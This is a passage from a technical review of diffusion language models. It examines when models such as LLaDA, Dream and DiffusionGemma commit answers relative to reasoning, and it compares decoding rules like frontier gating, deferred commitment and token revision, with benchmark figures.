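Yu and colleagues also propose a more formal condition, based on the gap

Δ = average H(answer token | prompt and tokens committed earlier) − average H(reasoning token | prompt and tokens committed earlier),

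where H is entropy. Order robustness should hold when Δ is clearly above zero and fail when it is near zero. They present this as a heuristic and prove nothing about it. One difficulty is that the definition measures each token's entropy given everything committed before it. If the answer commits after good reasoning, its entropy is low by then. In the left-to-right run on Mia's pens, the model committed the correct answer at a probability of 0.97 and most of the reasoning at lower ones, so Δ would probably be negative for a run that went exactly as it should. Comparing entropies early in the run, before the reasoning is visible, would fit the argument better.

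### How much the delay explains

LLaDA commits its answers late only at D3 and D4. At D1 and D2, which make up 63% of the benchmark, it commits them almost as early as in strict left-to-right order. At one token per step, only 10 to 13 tokens are visible by then, most of them in the answer line. Based on the shares and accuracies above, about five out of six of LLaDA's correct answer-first responses come from these two levels, so most of its success on this benchmark comes from problems it answers with almost no written reasoning.

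At D3, accuracy rises from about 25% at step 20 to about 35% at the end of the run, which is the best evidence that later steps help. But D3 is only a quarter of the benchmark, so the gain adds less than three points to overall accuracy. The model commits to correct D3 answers at about step 30 on average. Since the average for all D3 answers is step 63.1, it must commit to wrong ones at around step 80, most likely because harder sums take longer and go wrong more often.

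At D4, LLaDA got one answer right out of 109. Committing at step 203 did not help it solve these problems, and it committed to the one correct answer notably earlier than to the wrong ones. Yu and colleagues take this as a sign that an appropriate delay is associated with success, but one case can't support that conclusion.

A late step number doesn't show that the reasoning came first, because the paper's tables don't report when the reasoning was committed. Padding may take up many of the earlier steps, and Yu and colleagues list no correction for it among their settings. If a response needs 100 positions and padding fills the other 156 first, an answer committed at step 203 follows fewer than 50 tokens of actual text.

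The list of values gives another check on the order. On the 256-position canvas, the predicted list reached an F1 score of 0.95 at step 87 for D1, 49 for D2, 63 for D3 and 20 for D4. LLaDA committed the answer well before that at D1 and D2, and at about the same time at D3. At D1, it evidently added up the right numbers by reading them from the passage, without first settling what the list at the bottom would contain. It may still have found the values by then, since part of the delay may come from uncertainty about where on the canvas the list would go.

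### Changing the decoding rule

Yu and colleagues repeated the ReasonOrderQA test with other decoding rules for LLaDA. The drops in the last column are relative to the reasoning-first score.

| Model and rule | Reasoning first | Answer first | Points lost | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA, largest margin | 74.7% | 60.0% | 14.7 | 19.7% |
| LLaDA, highest probability | 69.0% | 57.3% | 11.7 | 17.0% |
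| LLaDA, lowest entropy | 60.4% | 54.5% | 5.9 | 9.8% |
| LLaDA, random | 60.1% | 51.1% | 9.0 | 15.0% |
| LLaDA, left to right | 64.0% | 47.2% | 16.8 | 26.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91.8% | 29.4% | 62.4 | 68.0% |

The left-to-right row is the hardest to explain by commitment order. When LLaDA decodes left to right, it commits its answer by about step 13, before any of the reasoning, just as Qwen has to. Yet it scores 47.2%, almost 18 points above Qwen, possibly because it can compute at the masked positions to the right. That ability helped the small models that He and colleagues trained on puzzles. LLaDA and Qwen also differ in training data and in other ways, so LLaDA may just be better at this kind of sum without written steps. Dream would be a closer match for Qwen, but the table covers only LLaDA.

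The order in which LLaDA commits to tokens does seem to matter somewhat. Putting the answer first lowers its score by 16.8 points when it decodes left to right and by 11.7 when it uses the usual confidence rule. The difference of about five points is a rough estimate of how much the freedom to delay the answer helps here. It is small compared with Qwen's loss of 62.4 points.

Yu and colleagues conclude that order robustness comes from using the model's probabilities to choose positions. Random order uses none of that information, yet its relative drop is slightly smaller than that of the highest-probability rule. Random order also delays answers, but without regard to difficulty. On average, half of the other tokens are in place before any given answer token. The best evidence that the probabilities help is that random order and the entropy rule both score about 60% with the reasoning first,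 but the entropy rule scores 3.4 points higher with the answer first.

In the table, LLaDA drops 17.0% with its default rule, which also contradicts the paper's summary. The abstract gives a maximum relative loss of 14% for diffusion models, and the conclusion gives a maximum of 4% for those trained from scratch. The 4% fits only GSM8K, where LLaDA lost 2 points from a score of about 57%, and the abstract's limit also leaves out Dream.

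### Similar difficulty and long canvases

Yu and colleagues identify two conditions under which order robustness weakens. One is that the answer and the supporting text are about equally difficult. They argue that adding and subtracting three numbers at D2 is about as easy for the model as finding them, so the decoder can't use confidence to choose which to commit first. Accuracy at D2 stops improving after about step 20, as expected, because most of the answers are permanent by then.

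Similar difficulty can't be the whole reason, since D1 shares it and LLaDA gets 99% of D1 right. D2 differs because LLaDA is confident early and wrong almost half the time. Kim and No (2026), in *The Confidence Shortcut*, studied this kind of error in long additions. In 5,997 + 1,006 = 7,003, the first digit is 7 because a carry travels from the units through two columns that each add up to 9. A model that uses only 5 + 1 would write 6, and can be very confident in it because such long carries are rare.

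Kim and No gave LLaDA's base version 200 additions in which the carry chain ran through 28 columns. With confidence-based decoding, it got 8.5% wrong, and the errors included highly confident first digits that were off by one. The same model got all 200 right when it was made to start from the last digit. A small model trained only on addition also made this mistake. When it committed to a wrong digit, it had typically filled in less than a fifth of the answer digits along the chain. Confidence-based decoding can delay a hard answer only if the model's confidence in it is low, and in these additions it often wasn't.

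The other condition is a long canvas. With 64 positions, the list of values settled within 4 to 11 steps at every level, compared with 20 to 87 steps for 256 positions. After the list settled, accuracy kept rising on the short canvas but rose much less on the long one. Yu and colleagues suggest that it is harder for the model to estimate relative difficulty when it predicts more tokens at once. Part of the difference in steps is due to scale, because a run on the long canvas has four times as many steps. If the short runs also committed one token per step, the list settled proportionally later on the long canvas at D1 (34% of the way through the run, against 17%) but earlier at D4 (8% against 14%).

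Padding could account for the loss of accuracy on long canvases. In *Rainbow Padding*, Kim, Jeon and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned LLaDA's base version with either the usual end-of-text padding or a repeating cycle of seven padding tokens, so that no single token dominates the end of the canvas. With unrestricted decoding on 1,024 positions, the model trained with the usual padding scored 40.2% on GSM8K with responses of about 11 tokens, while the one trained with the cycle scored 79.6% with about 116 tokens. A long canvas is therefore not harmful in itself, at least with ordinary prompts. Nobody seems to have repeated the answer-first test with the changed padding.

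### Why Dream loses more

Dream loses 46 points on GSM8K when the prompt asks for the answer first, which Yu and colleagues attribute to the model's autoregressive origin. A preference for filling early positions first would explain the loss, because this prompt puts the answer in those positions.

Some measurements support this. *MDPO* (2025) reports that, on mathematics problems, Dream gives higher confidence to masked positions near the start of the canvas, while LLaDA gives higher confidence to those near both ends. *Rethinking the Generation Order of Block Diffusion Language Models* (2026) finds that Dream generates code in a more left-to-right order than LLaDA. But *Lost in Diffusion* (2026) finds that LLaDA works almost strictly from left to right and Dream more freely, which it attributes mainly to the decoding settings. Yeom and colleagues found that the format also affects when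 Dream commits to an answer. It does so late in ordinary solutions but almost immediately when a position is reserved for the answer.

Dream's origin also can't explain why its loss varies so much between benchmarks. On ReasonOrderQA it lost 16 points, close to LLaDA's 12 and far from Qwen's 62. Dream may be able to do ReasonOrderQA's short sums without written steps, but not the longer word problems in GSM8K.

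Newer diffusion models can also lose accuracy when software imposes an order on their output. *DConstrain* (2026) tested 2,495 tool calls, in which a model fills in named fields for another program, using a constrained decoder that allowed only valid output. When the decoder also fixed the order of the fields, accuracy fell from 81.6% for both models to 72.7% for LLaDA2.2 and 37.3% for DiffusionGemma. The test doesn't involve answers and reasoning, but producing fields in a fixed order is one of the uses Yu and colleagues had in mind for diffusion models.

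## Holding back the answer until more reasoning is written

Confidence-based decoding leaves an answer masked only while the model's confidence in it is low. A decoder can also delay the answer by rule, committing distant positions only after the text before them is filled in. Yeom and colleagues used such a rule in the most direct test so far of whether answering early reduces accuracy. They changed only which positions the decoder could commit, and kept the model, prompt and number of denoising steps the same.

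Their rule is called frontier gating. The frontier is the left-most mask on the canvas, at position f, and a masked position i may commit only if

i < f + w,

where the width w is normally 16. The model still predicts the whole canvas at every step, and the decoder picks the most confident position inside this window. The window moves along with the frontier, so it has no fixed boundaries as block decoding does.

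On the six-position canvas about Mia's pens, a width of 3 would keep the model from writing the answer at position 6 until the frontier reached position 4. The model would have to write "Bought 12 left" first, and its best guess for the answer changes from 2 to 7 once the 12 is visible.

Yeom and colleagues call their measure of commitment order the order gap:

g = t* − τ.

Here t* and τ are the median commitment steps of the answer and the reasoning, as fractions of the run, so g is negative in an answer-first trajectory. For the unrestricted run on Mia's pens, g = 0.50 − 0.75 = −0.25. Yeom and colleagues also measure backfill, the share of reasoning tokens that commit after the answer, which here is three out of four, or 75%. Neither g nor backfill depends on whether the reasoning is correct.

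### Step-by-step prompts on GSM8K

The GSM8K test used LLaDA-8B with 512 positions, one token per step and lowered confidence for end-of-text tokens. The first prompt's only instruction was to finish with "The answer is X", and the second added "Let's think step by step." LLaDA nearly always reasoned under both prompts, and at about the same length. The table gives the results on 1,069 questions.

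| Prompt | Unrestricted | Frontier gating | Gain from gating | Answer-first when unrestricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format only | 76.9% | 82.5% | 5.6 points | 15.9% |
| Step by step | 74.3% | 83.2% | 8.9 points | 24.5% |

The extra sentence makes gating more useful by

(83.2 − 74.3) − (82.5 − 76.9) = 8.9 − 5.6 = 3.3 points,

with a 90% interval from 1.5 to 5.1. An earlier set of 247 questions, which Yeom and colleagues had used to develop the analysis, gave 7.7 points, so the larger set is the better guide. Most of the 3.3 points comes from unrestricted decoding, which loses 2.6 points when the prompt asks for step-by-step reasoning. The gated decoder's gain of 0.7 could be chance. Gating also helps by 5.6 points without the extra sentence, which is a bigger effect than the interaction.

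When a third prompt asked for only the answer, every output was token-for-token identical with and without gating, because a seven-token response never extends beyond the window.

Gating corrected errors in answer-first runs much more often than errors in other runs: 59.5% versus 16.4% with the format-only prompt, and 57.6% versus 21.9% with the step-by-step prompt. We would expect this difference if early answers cause errors, but it doesn't prove that they do. At temperature zero, gating forces an answer-first run to change, while a run that already stayed close to the frontier will mostly repeat itself, including its mistakes. Some of the corrections may therefore come simply from getting a different second attempt.

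Harder problems produce more answer-first runs, with the share rising from 4.5% to 41.1% as GSM8K solutions get longer. This and the finding in *Thinking Out of Order* that hard answers commit late under answer-first prompts can both be true, because a longer solution leaves more reasoning unwritten when the answer commits, even if the answer commits no earlier. Yeom and colleagues found that answers to harder GSM8K problems committed slightly later.

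### Short and long canvases on MATH-500

Early answers are much more common on competition problems. With 512 positions, 73.9% of LLaDA-8B's responses to MATH-500 were answer-first. The model typically committed the answer 23% of the way through the run and the median reasoning token at 50%. Gating delayed the answer until 96% of the way through and raised accuracy from 27.5% to 35.6%.

The benefit depends on canvas length. In the table, the backfill column and the one after it describe unrestricted decoding, and the last column shows the gain from gating in points, with its 90% interval.

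| Model | Positions | Backfill | Share of canvas holding reasoning before the answer | Gain from gating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B | 256 | 80% | 19% | 9.3 (4.9 to 13.8) |
| LLaDA-8B | 512 | 77% | 22% | 8.1 (3.6 to 12.6) |
| LLaDA-8B | 768 | 46% | 29% | 1.2 (−2.0 to 4.5) |
| LLaDA-8B | 1,024 | 2% | 31% | 0.4 (−3.2 to 4.0) |
| LLaDA-1.5 | 256 | 84% | 15% | 13.0 (8.1 to 17.8) |
| LLaDA-1.5 | 512 | 80% | 20% | 6.9 (2.0 to 11.7) |
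| LLaDA-1.5 | 1,024 | 6% | 25% | 4.9 (1.2 to 8.5) |
| Dream-7B | 256 | 2% | 67% | 3.2 (0.4 to 6.1) |
| Dream-7B | 512 | 2% | 40% | 2.4 (−0.8 to 5.7) |
| Dream-7B | 1,024 | 1% | 21% | 5.3 (2.4 to 8.5) |

With 256 positions and unrestricted decoding, LLaDA-8B writes only about 50 tokens of reasoning before its answer and fills most of the remaining space with text that can no longer affect the answer. Gating raises the number of tokens before the answer to about 245. With 1,024 positions, unrestricted decoding already produces about 320 tokens before the answer, so gating can add less. Gated decoding with 256 positions scored slightly higher than unrestricted decoding with 512 (29.6% against 27.5%).

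The reason a longer canvas delays the answer is less clear. One possibility is that confidence-based decoders tend to fill both ends of the canvas early. LLaDA's gated solutions take about 480 tokens when the canvas is long enough, so the last positions would hold the answer on a short canvas but padding on a long one. Yeom and colleagues didn't test this explanation. They did find that the typical figures don't describe every run, since even with 1,024 positions, 43% of LLaDA-8B's runs still had backfill of 10% or more.

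Dream usually commits its answer after the reasoning at every canvas length, yet gating still seems to help it a little. Part of the gain at 1,024 positions comes from 54 wrong unrestricted responses that ran to the end of the canvas. Without those questions, the gain falls to 1.0 point, which is indistinguishable from zero. LLaDA-1.5's gain is harder to explain, because it is still 4.9 points after the model's backfill has almost disappeared.

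Delaying the answer longer doesn't always improve accuracy. On LLaDA-8B, widths of 1, 4, 16, 64 and 128 all beat unrestricted decoding. The answer's timing differed reliably among these widths, but accuracy did not. The benefit seems to come from preventing the model from committing to very distant tokens, and delaying the answer further seems to add little.

### Delaying one position

Gating changes the order of the whole response, so it can't isolate the answer. Yeom and colleagues therefore designed an experiment that delays a single token:

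1. Turn 640 GSM8K questions into multiple-choice questions with four options. The wrong options are answers to other questions, of the same order of magnitude as the right one.
2. Lay out the canvas in advance, with 280 masks for the reasoning, the words "Final answer:" and one mask for the letter.
3. Run the model freely and record when each position commits.
4. Run it again, but block the answer position until step 140, about halfway.
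5. Run it a third time with the answer free, and block one reasoning token until step 140 instead. Choose the token that committed closest in time to the answer in the free run.

The last run is the control. Blocking any position makes the decoder commit a different one instead, which changes the context for all later steps. Early choices strongly influence the rest of a run, so even an arbitrary early change might raise accuracy. If blocking a reasoning token helped as much as blocking the answer, the gain would not come from delaying the answer specifically.

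| Model | Free | Reasoning token delayed | Answer delayed | Answer minus reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B | 86.7% | 87.5% | 90.0% | 2.5 points |
| LLaDA-1.5 | 87.5% | 88.4% | 90.6% | 2.2 points |
| Dream-7B | 55.3% | 55.8% | 69.7% | 13.9 points |

Delaying the reasoning token changed accuracy by less than a point in every model, even though on LLaDA-8B it displaced more of the decoder's choices than delaying the answer did (a median of 115, compared with 81.5). So the position of the delayed token matters, though the evidence for this is fairly thin for the LLaDA models. LLaDA-1.5 got 28 questions right only with the answer delayed and 14 right only with the reasoning token delayed. For Dream, the counts were 113 and 24.

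Dream's larger gain partly reflects its low starting point. Compared with the free run, delaying the answer removed about a third of Dream's errors and about a quarter of each LLaDA model's errors. Nobody has explained why Dream does so badly in this format even though it beats LLaDA-8B on MATH-500.

The main weakness is the reserved answer slot. In this layout, LLaDA-8B commits its answer after about 2% of the run (around the sixth step) and Dream after 0.7% (around the second), compared with 23% and 42% on ordinary MATH-500 solutions. The tasks also differ, but the layout probably causes much of the early commitment that the delay then corrects. Methods that reserve answer positions for early exit may create the same problem unless they keep those positions masked.

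The control also matches the answer's timing but not its influence on the surrounding text. An answer letter may affect that text more than a typical reasoning token does, and delaying another influential token, such as the operator in the first calculation, might help just as much.

### Frontier order in other models

*Fast at the Frontier, Wrong at the Fallback* (Makarov, Xu and Kang, 2026) provides evidence from ordinary solutions. It tested LLaDA-8B and three models trained to decode in blocks (Fast-dLLM v2 and two sizes of Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion). The decoder commits every token in the current block whose probability is at least 0.9. If there are none, it falls back on the most probable token, wherever it is.

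The experiments used blocks of 128 positions, or 256 for LLaDA, and compared several restrictions on decoding order. The strictest, frontier-only decoding, commits only the unbroken run of confident tokens that starts at the frontier, or the frontier token alone if the model isn't confident in it. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K, with two prompts for LLaDA.

| Restriction | Nemotron 3B | Nemotron 8B | LLaDA, prompt A | LLaDA, prompt B | Fast-dLLM v2 |
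|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1% | 87.3% | 50.6% | 35.5% | 79.4% |
| End-of-text only at the frontier | 86.2% | 91.0% | 54.0% | 57.4% | 79.5% |
| Frontier gating, width 16 | 87.3% | 90.9% | 72.6% | 80.7% | 80.8% |
| Frontier-only | 87.6% | 90.1% | 71.6% | 82.3% | 85.4% |

Frontier gating recovers most of the loss on Nemotron and LLaDA. On Nemotron, the loss comes almost entirely from committing end-of-text tokens too early, which leaves no room for the rest of the solution. LLaDA also commits ordinary words too early. On Fast-dLLM v2, committing confident tokens only a few positions ahead harms the results, so a width of 16 is too large. The finding that width hardly matters seems to hold for LLaDA but not for every model.

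Order affects accuracy much more than parallelism does here. Decoding one token per step in the same order changed GSM8K accuracy by about two points or less. Frontier-only decoding also loses little speed. In the 34 settings compared, it decoded at least 92% as many tokens per pass as the unrestricted rule, because few tokens far from the frontier reach high confidence.

To find the commitments that start failures, Makarov and colleagues took problems that strict left-to-right decoding solved and the unrestricted rule failed, and located the first commitment at which the two runs differed. Fallback commitments made up 11% to 35% of all commitments but started 61% to 72% of these failures. They then reran each failure, allowing only frontier commitments at that one step. On GSM8K with blocks of 128, this repaired 47.4% of Fast-dLLM v2's failures, while the same change at a similar earlier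 step repaired 8.2%. For the smaller Nemotron, the repair rates were 44.2% and 29.2%. This test needs no reserved slot, so it supports the view that premature commitments cause errors in normal text, though they can involve any token, not just the answer.

The two groups got different results on code. Yeom and colleagues found no benefit from gating LLaDA-8B, with changes of −1.2 points on HumanEval and −0.4 on MBPP. They suggest that a function has no short answer that could be committed separately from its reasoning. On the smaller Nemotron, gating raised HumanEval from 64.6% to 70.7% and MBPP from 63.5% to 72.0%, but restricting end-of-text tokens alone gave 70.1% and 69.8%. Yeom and colleagues had already lowered the confidence of those tokens when they compared gated and unrestricted decoding on code, which accounts for most of the difference in the gating results. Frontier-only decoding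 still reached 81.1% on HumanEval, so commitment order can matter inside a function, at least for Nemotron.

### Deferred Commitment Decoding

Block decoding also holds back the answer, but it has to fill every position in the current block before moving on, including uncertain ones near the right edge whose neighbours are still blank. *Deferred Commitment Decoding for Diffusion Language Models* (Shu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) replaces the blocks with a sliding window. The window starts at the leftmost mask and extends to the right until it contains 16 masks or 128 positions in total. The decoder commits tokens in the window whose probability is at least 0.9, or the most confident token if none reaches that threshold.

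Because the limit counts masks instead of positions, the model can leave an uncertain token masked while it writes well past it. One MBPP problem is to find the elements that occur only once in a list. With blocks, Dream reached the end of a block and wrote the condition "if i not in tup", which checks the wrong list. With the sliding window, it left the last word of that line masked until it had written "res.append" on the next line, and then correctly filled in "res".

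The average gain over block decoding was 1.73 points across models and tasks, and decoding took about the same time. For LLaDA-8B without caching, GSM8K rose from 78.3% to 79.1% and MATH-500 from 40.2% to 41.0%. Both gains are small enough to be due to chance. The largest gain, 16.5 points, was on an instruction-following test with NBDiff, a model trained on several block sizes. Small gains are not surprising, since the baseline already works roughly from left to right. Window size was tested only on MATH-500, where much wider windows lowered accuracy.

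Shu and colleagues also argue that their method, deferred commitment, beats the early-exit rule Prophet by a wide margin because early decoding damages the output. Their table doesn't support this. Its 30.5% for Prophet on HumanEval with LLaDA is the score Li and colleagues published from their own set-up, where full decoding also scored 30.5%. The gap between that and deferred commitment's 43.9% must come from differences in the set-up.

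Deferring uncertain tokens does not always defer the answer. If a wrong answer is inside the window and the model is confident in it, the decoder commits it immediately.

### Taking committed tokens back

Another approach lets the model write the answer early and revise it later. *Wide-In, Narrow-Out* (Hong, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduced WINO, a training-free method that drafts many tokens at once, checks them against the text on both sides, and masks again those that look wrong.

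However, a model that checks its own text may accept its own mistakes. In *Revise, Don't Freeze*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put LLaDA's wrong predictions on the canvas and had the model predict the same positions again. It repeated the wrong token 70.1% of the time and gave the right one 9.2% of the time. Every visible token in its training had been correct, so it had no practice in detecting wrong ones.

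Yu and colleagues' sampler, D3IM, predicts every position again at each step, keeps the most confident predictions and masks the rest. On the original LLaDA, it lowered GSM8K accuracy from 55.3% to 48.0% with 64 steps for 256 positions. In one problem, the model kept switching the same positions between words and line breaks. Yu and colleagues then briefly trained the model on texts containing its own confident errors, with the true text as the target. Afterwards, it repeated wrong tokens only 17.0% of the time, and D3IM scored 68.3% with 64 steps and 73.8% with 256. But these runs did not divide the text into blocks, and LLaDA reaches similar or higher scores with blocks of 32 and no revision, though with different prompts.

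Another experiment printed the answer before the reasoning on 200 questions. The trained model with D3IM scored 68.0% in this format and 66.0% in the usual one. The original model with ordinary decoding didn't lose accuracy either, scoring 56.0% with the answer first and 55.5% in the usual format, so the result doesn't show that revision corrects early answers.

Training the model to recognise its errors has produced strong scores elsewhere, but revision may account for little of this. *Don't Settle Too Early* (Huang, Wang et al., 2025) describes RemeDi, which adds a second set of layers to LLaDA to score each token and remasks those with low scores. After fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, it reached 89.1% on GSM8K and 73.2% on HumanEval. When Huang and colleagues compared this fine-tuning with ordinary fine-tuning on the same data, the difference was 0.5 points on GSM8K, 2.6 on MATH-500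 and 1.8 (three problems) on HumanEval. RemeDi does remask more tokens on harder problems, from about 9 per block of 32 on the easiest MATH-500 levels to 14 on the hardest.

Revision helps most when the decoder commits many tokens at once. Zheng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Diffusion Language Models Reconsider Their Commitments?*, trained a small model to choose which Sudoku cells to fill and which to change. At one cell per step, it solved 98.3% of puzzles, compared with 98.1% for the best model without revision. At 32 cells per step, it solved 71.6%, compared with 57.4%. Delaying revision until more of the context was in place improved accuracy and more than halved the number of changes, so the model needs context to correct a token as well as to choose one.

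The text already written can also keep a model from correcting its answer. In *Learning When Diffusion Language Models Should Regenerate*, Oh, Kim and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned LLaDA to solve 4 × 4 Sudoku puzzles with written deductions, and collected 77 puzzles that it got wrong. They used the solutions to mask only the incorrect cells and let the model fill them again, which fixed only 6 puzzles. When they masked a single wrong digit, the model still gave that digit an average probability of 0.869, or 0.962 if they waited sixteen steps before masking it. Also masking a fixed amount of the written reasoning fixed at most 13 puzzles.

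This is a serious problem when the model commits to an answer before writing its reasoning. In the problem about Kylar's glasses, LLaDA wrote the answer, 48, first and then wrote "$30 + $18" to match it. Masking the 48 again would leave that sum in place, so the model would probably write 48 again.

Two other papers also address how unreliable tokens affect the tokens around them. *Remask, Don't Replace* (2026) criticises LLaDA2.1 for overwriting a doubtful token with another one, because a wrong replacement continues to mislead the predictions of neighbouring tokens, whereas a mask gives them no false cue. *Dependency-Aware Revocable Decoding for Efficient Diffusion Large Language Model Inference* (2026) points out that unreliable tokens also distort the checks on other tokens, and its method controls which tokens each check can use.

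Oh and colleagues instead discard whole blocks. They train a verifier to predict, from a partly finished canvas, whether the final answer will be correct. If the score after a block of 32 tokens is too low, the model generates four alternatives and keeps the one with the highest score, or the original if none is better. For LLaDA's base version, fine-tuned on GSM8K, this raised the average over five mathematics and coding benchmarks from 35.3% to 43.4%, at 1.9 to 3.5 times the computation. On GSM8K, 114 of the 154 corrected answers diverged from the original in the first block, before much of the reasoning depended on the mistake.

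## DiffusionGemma: refining 256 tokens at a time

LLaDA is poor at spotting its own mistakes because every visible token in its training was correct. DiffusionGemma, which Google DeepMind released in June 2026, trains on text in which some of the visible tokens are random, so it has to learn which ones are correct. It can change any token on the canvas until the canvas is finished. It has 25.2 billion parameters, which makes it much larger than the models in most of the order experiments, although only about 3.8 billion are active for any one token.

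The DiffusionGemma team converted the model from Gemma 4 26B A4B, an autoregressive model, using less than a tenth of the tokens used to train Gemma 4. In *DiffusionGemma*, O'Donoghue and Flennerhag (2026) advertised text generation up to four times faster. The team's *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026) describes the method and the resulting loss of accuracy.

### From random tokens to a finished canvas

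DiffusionGemma generates text as follows:

1. Run the prompt through the network once, from left to right, and store the intermediate results.
2. Fill a canvas of 256 positions with random tokens from the vocabulary.
3. Pass the canvas through the network, which predicts a probability for every token at every position. Each position can draw on the prompt and on the whole canvas.
4. Sample a token at each position. Keep those with the lowest entropy, using the entropy-bounded rule with a limit of 0.1, and put new random tokens everywhere else.
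5. Summarise the predictions at each position in a vector, and pass these vectors to the next step along with the canvas.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until the predictions are confident and stable, then output the most likely token at every position.

The vector in step 5 is a weighted average,

s = Σ p(v) · e(v), where the sum runs over all tokens v in the vocabulary.

Here p(v) is the probability of token v at that position, and e(v) is the token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it inside the network. If the model assigns probability 0.6 to "8" and 0.4 to "9", the vector is 0.6 · e(8) + 0.4 · e(9). Without this technique, called self-conditioning, replacing an uncertain token with a random one would discard everything the model had computed about that position.

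Refinement stops when the average entropy over the canvas is at most 0.005 and the most likely tokens are the same as in the previous step. Prophet can stop on a confident answer alone, but this rule applies to the whole canvas. It can still be met when one token is uncertain, because an average of 0.005 over 256 positions allows a total of 1.28 nats, more than the entropy of a choice among three equally likely tokens. The limit is 48 steps, but a canvas typically takes 12 to 16. GSM8K problems take about 9 and competitive programming problems about 17.

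The finished canvas then joins the prompt, and the model starts a new one. Order is therefore free within a canvas and strictly left-to-right between canvases, as in block decoding with very large blocks. In its thinking mode, DiffusionGemma writes out long reasoning before its response. Its output in this mode averaged 4,001 tokens over seven benchmarks, or about 16 canvases. In an output that long, most of the reasoning is already fixed when the model starts the canvas that holds the answer. The model can settle on an answer before the reasoning above it only if both are on the same canvas, as they often are in short responses without thinking.

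### What commitment means when tokens can change

Unlike LLaDA, DiffusionGemma chooses again at every step which tokens to keep, so it may accept a token at one step and replace it with a random one at the next. All 256 tokens become permanent together, only when the canvas is finished, so strictly speaking there is no commitment order within a canvas. Researchers can still record when the model first accepts each token, or when its prediction stops changing.

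*Neither Parallel Nor Sequential* (Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi, 2026) recorded when each token was first accepted in 600 responses to six kinds of prompt. It compared this order with reading order using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if the model accepts tokens strictly from left to right, 0 if the two orders are unrelated, and −1 if it accepts them strictly from right to left. For mathematics, code, factual questions and open-ended requests, τ was between 0.43 and 0.60. For JSON, a rigid data format, it was −0.04, so the model accepted tokens in no particular direction.

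These values reflect a moderate preference for working from left to right. They are coarse because the model often accepted 13 to 26 tokens in a single step, and tokens accepted together have no order. When Asaria and colleagues included the end-of-text padding, τ fell to about −0.9, because the model accepts padding first. Counting the padding, which also distorts comparisons on LLaDA, would therefore have reversed the conclusion.

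DiffusionGemma withdrew accepted tokens 4,524 times, and it did so at least once in 380 of the 600 responses. Low entropy at acceptance predicted a correct answer fairly well on GSM8K, with an AUC of 0.75, but no better than chance on factual questions (0.47). The model solved only 76% of the GSM8K problems in this test, compared with about 96% in Google DeepMind's, so the set-up here evidently lowered its score.

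### Speed and its price

On one H100, a common data-centre chip, a denoising step takes 13.56 milliseconds and yields 19.74 tokens on average, so the model generates

19.74 / 0.01356 ≈ 1,456 tokens per second.

Gemma 4 generates 204 tokens per second on the same chip, or 303 with a small added predictor that guesses several tokens ahead. DiffusionGemma processes 256 positions per pass, but a pass takes only 3.2 times as much GPU time as Gemma 4's single-token pass. A chip serving one user spends most of its time moving weights out of memory, so the extra calculations use capacity that would otherwise be idle. That spare capacity disappears as the number of simultaneous requests grows, and from about 32 requests, Gemma 4 has the higher total output.

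Much of the speed comes from a second stage of training, which both rewards good responses and teaches the model to reach them in fewer steps. This stage raised tokens per pass from 5 to nearly 20 and the average score on GPQA-Diamond and LiveCodeBench by 10 points. It also roughly halved response length. Before this stage, the model often fell into loops when limited to 48 steps. In one physics problem, it derived the right formula, checked it repeatedly, and then filled the rest of its output with closing brackets.

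The converted weights can still run autoregressively. The next table compares both modes with the original Gemma 4 and Mercury 2, all with thinking on. Mercury 2 is a commercial diffusion model from Inception Labs, whose first Mercury model was the earliest commercial diffusion language model, according to *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* (2026).

| Benchmark | DiffusionGemma, diffusion | DiffusionGemma, left to right | Gemma 4 | Mercury 2 |
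|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 96.3% | 96.6% | 96.7% | 96.5% |
| AIME 2026 (competition mathematics) | 69.1% | 84.2% | 88.3% | 91.7% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate science) | 73.2% | 79.8% | 82.3% | 75.2% |
| BIG-Bench Extra Hard (mixed reasoning) | 47.6% | 59.1% | 64.8% | 48.9% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 69.1% | 71.4% | 77.1% | 79.4% |
| Tokens per second | 1,479 | 204 | 303 | 600 |

On GSM8K, the benchmark behind most of the order experiments, the decoding mode makes no visible difference. On AIME, the same weights score 15 points lower with diffusion than with left-to-right decoding, which recovers most of the loss from the conversion. On LiveCodeBench, left-to-right decoding recovers less than a third of the loss. But the two modes differ in more than order. Left-to-right decoding uses a full pass for every token and writes responses that are about 30% longer, and the second training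 stage prepared the model specifically for diffusion with few steps. AIME also has only 30 problems a year, so 15 points is about five problems.

Mercury 2's speed in the table is an estimate. The DiffusionGemma team timed requests to its public interface and fitted a model to separate generation time from prompt-reading time and fixed delays. Inception Labs reports about 1,000 tokens per second for Mercury 2 on newer chips. DiffusionGemma is faster than either figure, but Mercury 2 is clearly better at competition mathematics and programming.

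The released model solved none of the Sudoku test puzzles, where a free order ought to help, and used about 41 steps per canvas. Fine-tuning a small set of added weights on Sudoku raised the score to 84.4% and reduced the steps to about 11. The original score partly measures how well the model follows the prompt, since in the published example it attempted the puzzle in its hidden reasoning but never gave a final grid. Still, a large model that can fill cells in any order doesn't automatically use that ability well.

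### Answers that change as the reasoning fills in

The DiffusionGemma team gave their model and Gemma 4 the problem 7 × (√(111 + 10) − 3) − 9² and told them to give the answer first, with no hidden thinking. Gemma 4 wrote −1, worked through the calculation, found −25 and appended a correction. DiffusionGemma also guessed −1 at first, but changed it to −15 at the next step and then to −25, and finished in five steps. Its final output contains only the correct answer followed by correct reasoning. LLaDA could not revise its early 48 in this way in the problem about Kylar's glasses.

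In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) looked for such behaviour more systematically. They displayed the model's most likely tokens at every position after every step, and described several patterns that an autoregressive model can't produce.

**Length before content.** Asked to explain photosynthesis in two sentences, DiffusionGemma was nearly certain after one step that everything beyond position 55 would be padding, although it hadn't yet settled most of the words. The finished response had 50 tokens. Engels and colleagues turned these predictions into an estimate,

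expected length = Σ (1 − probability of padding at position i), where the sum runs over the canvas.

Across requests for different numbers of sentences, the length estimate was already close to the final length after the first step, and two steps later it was almost perfect.

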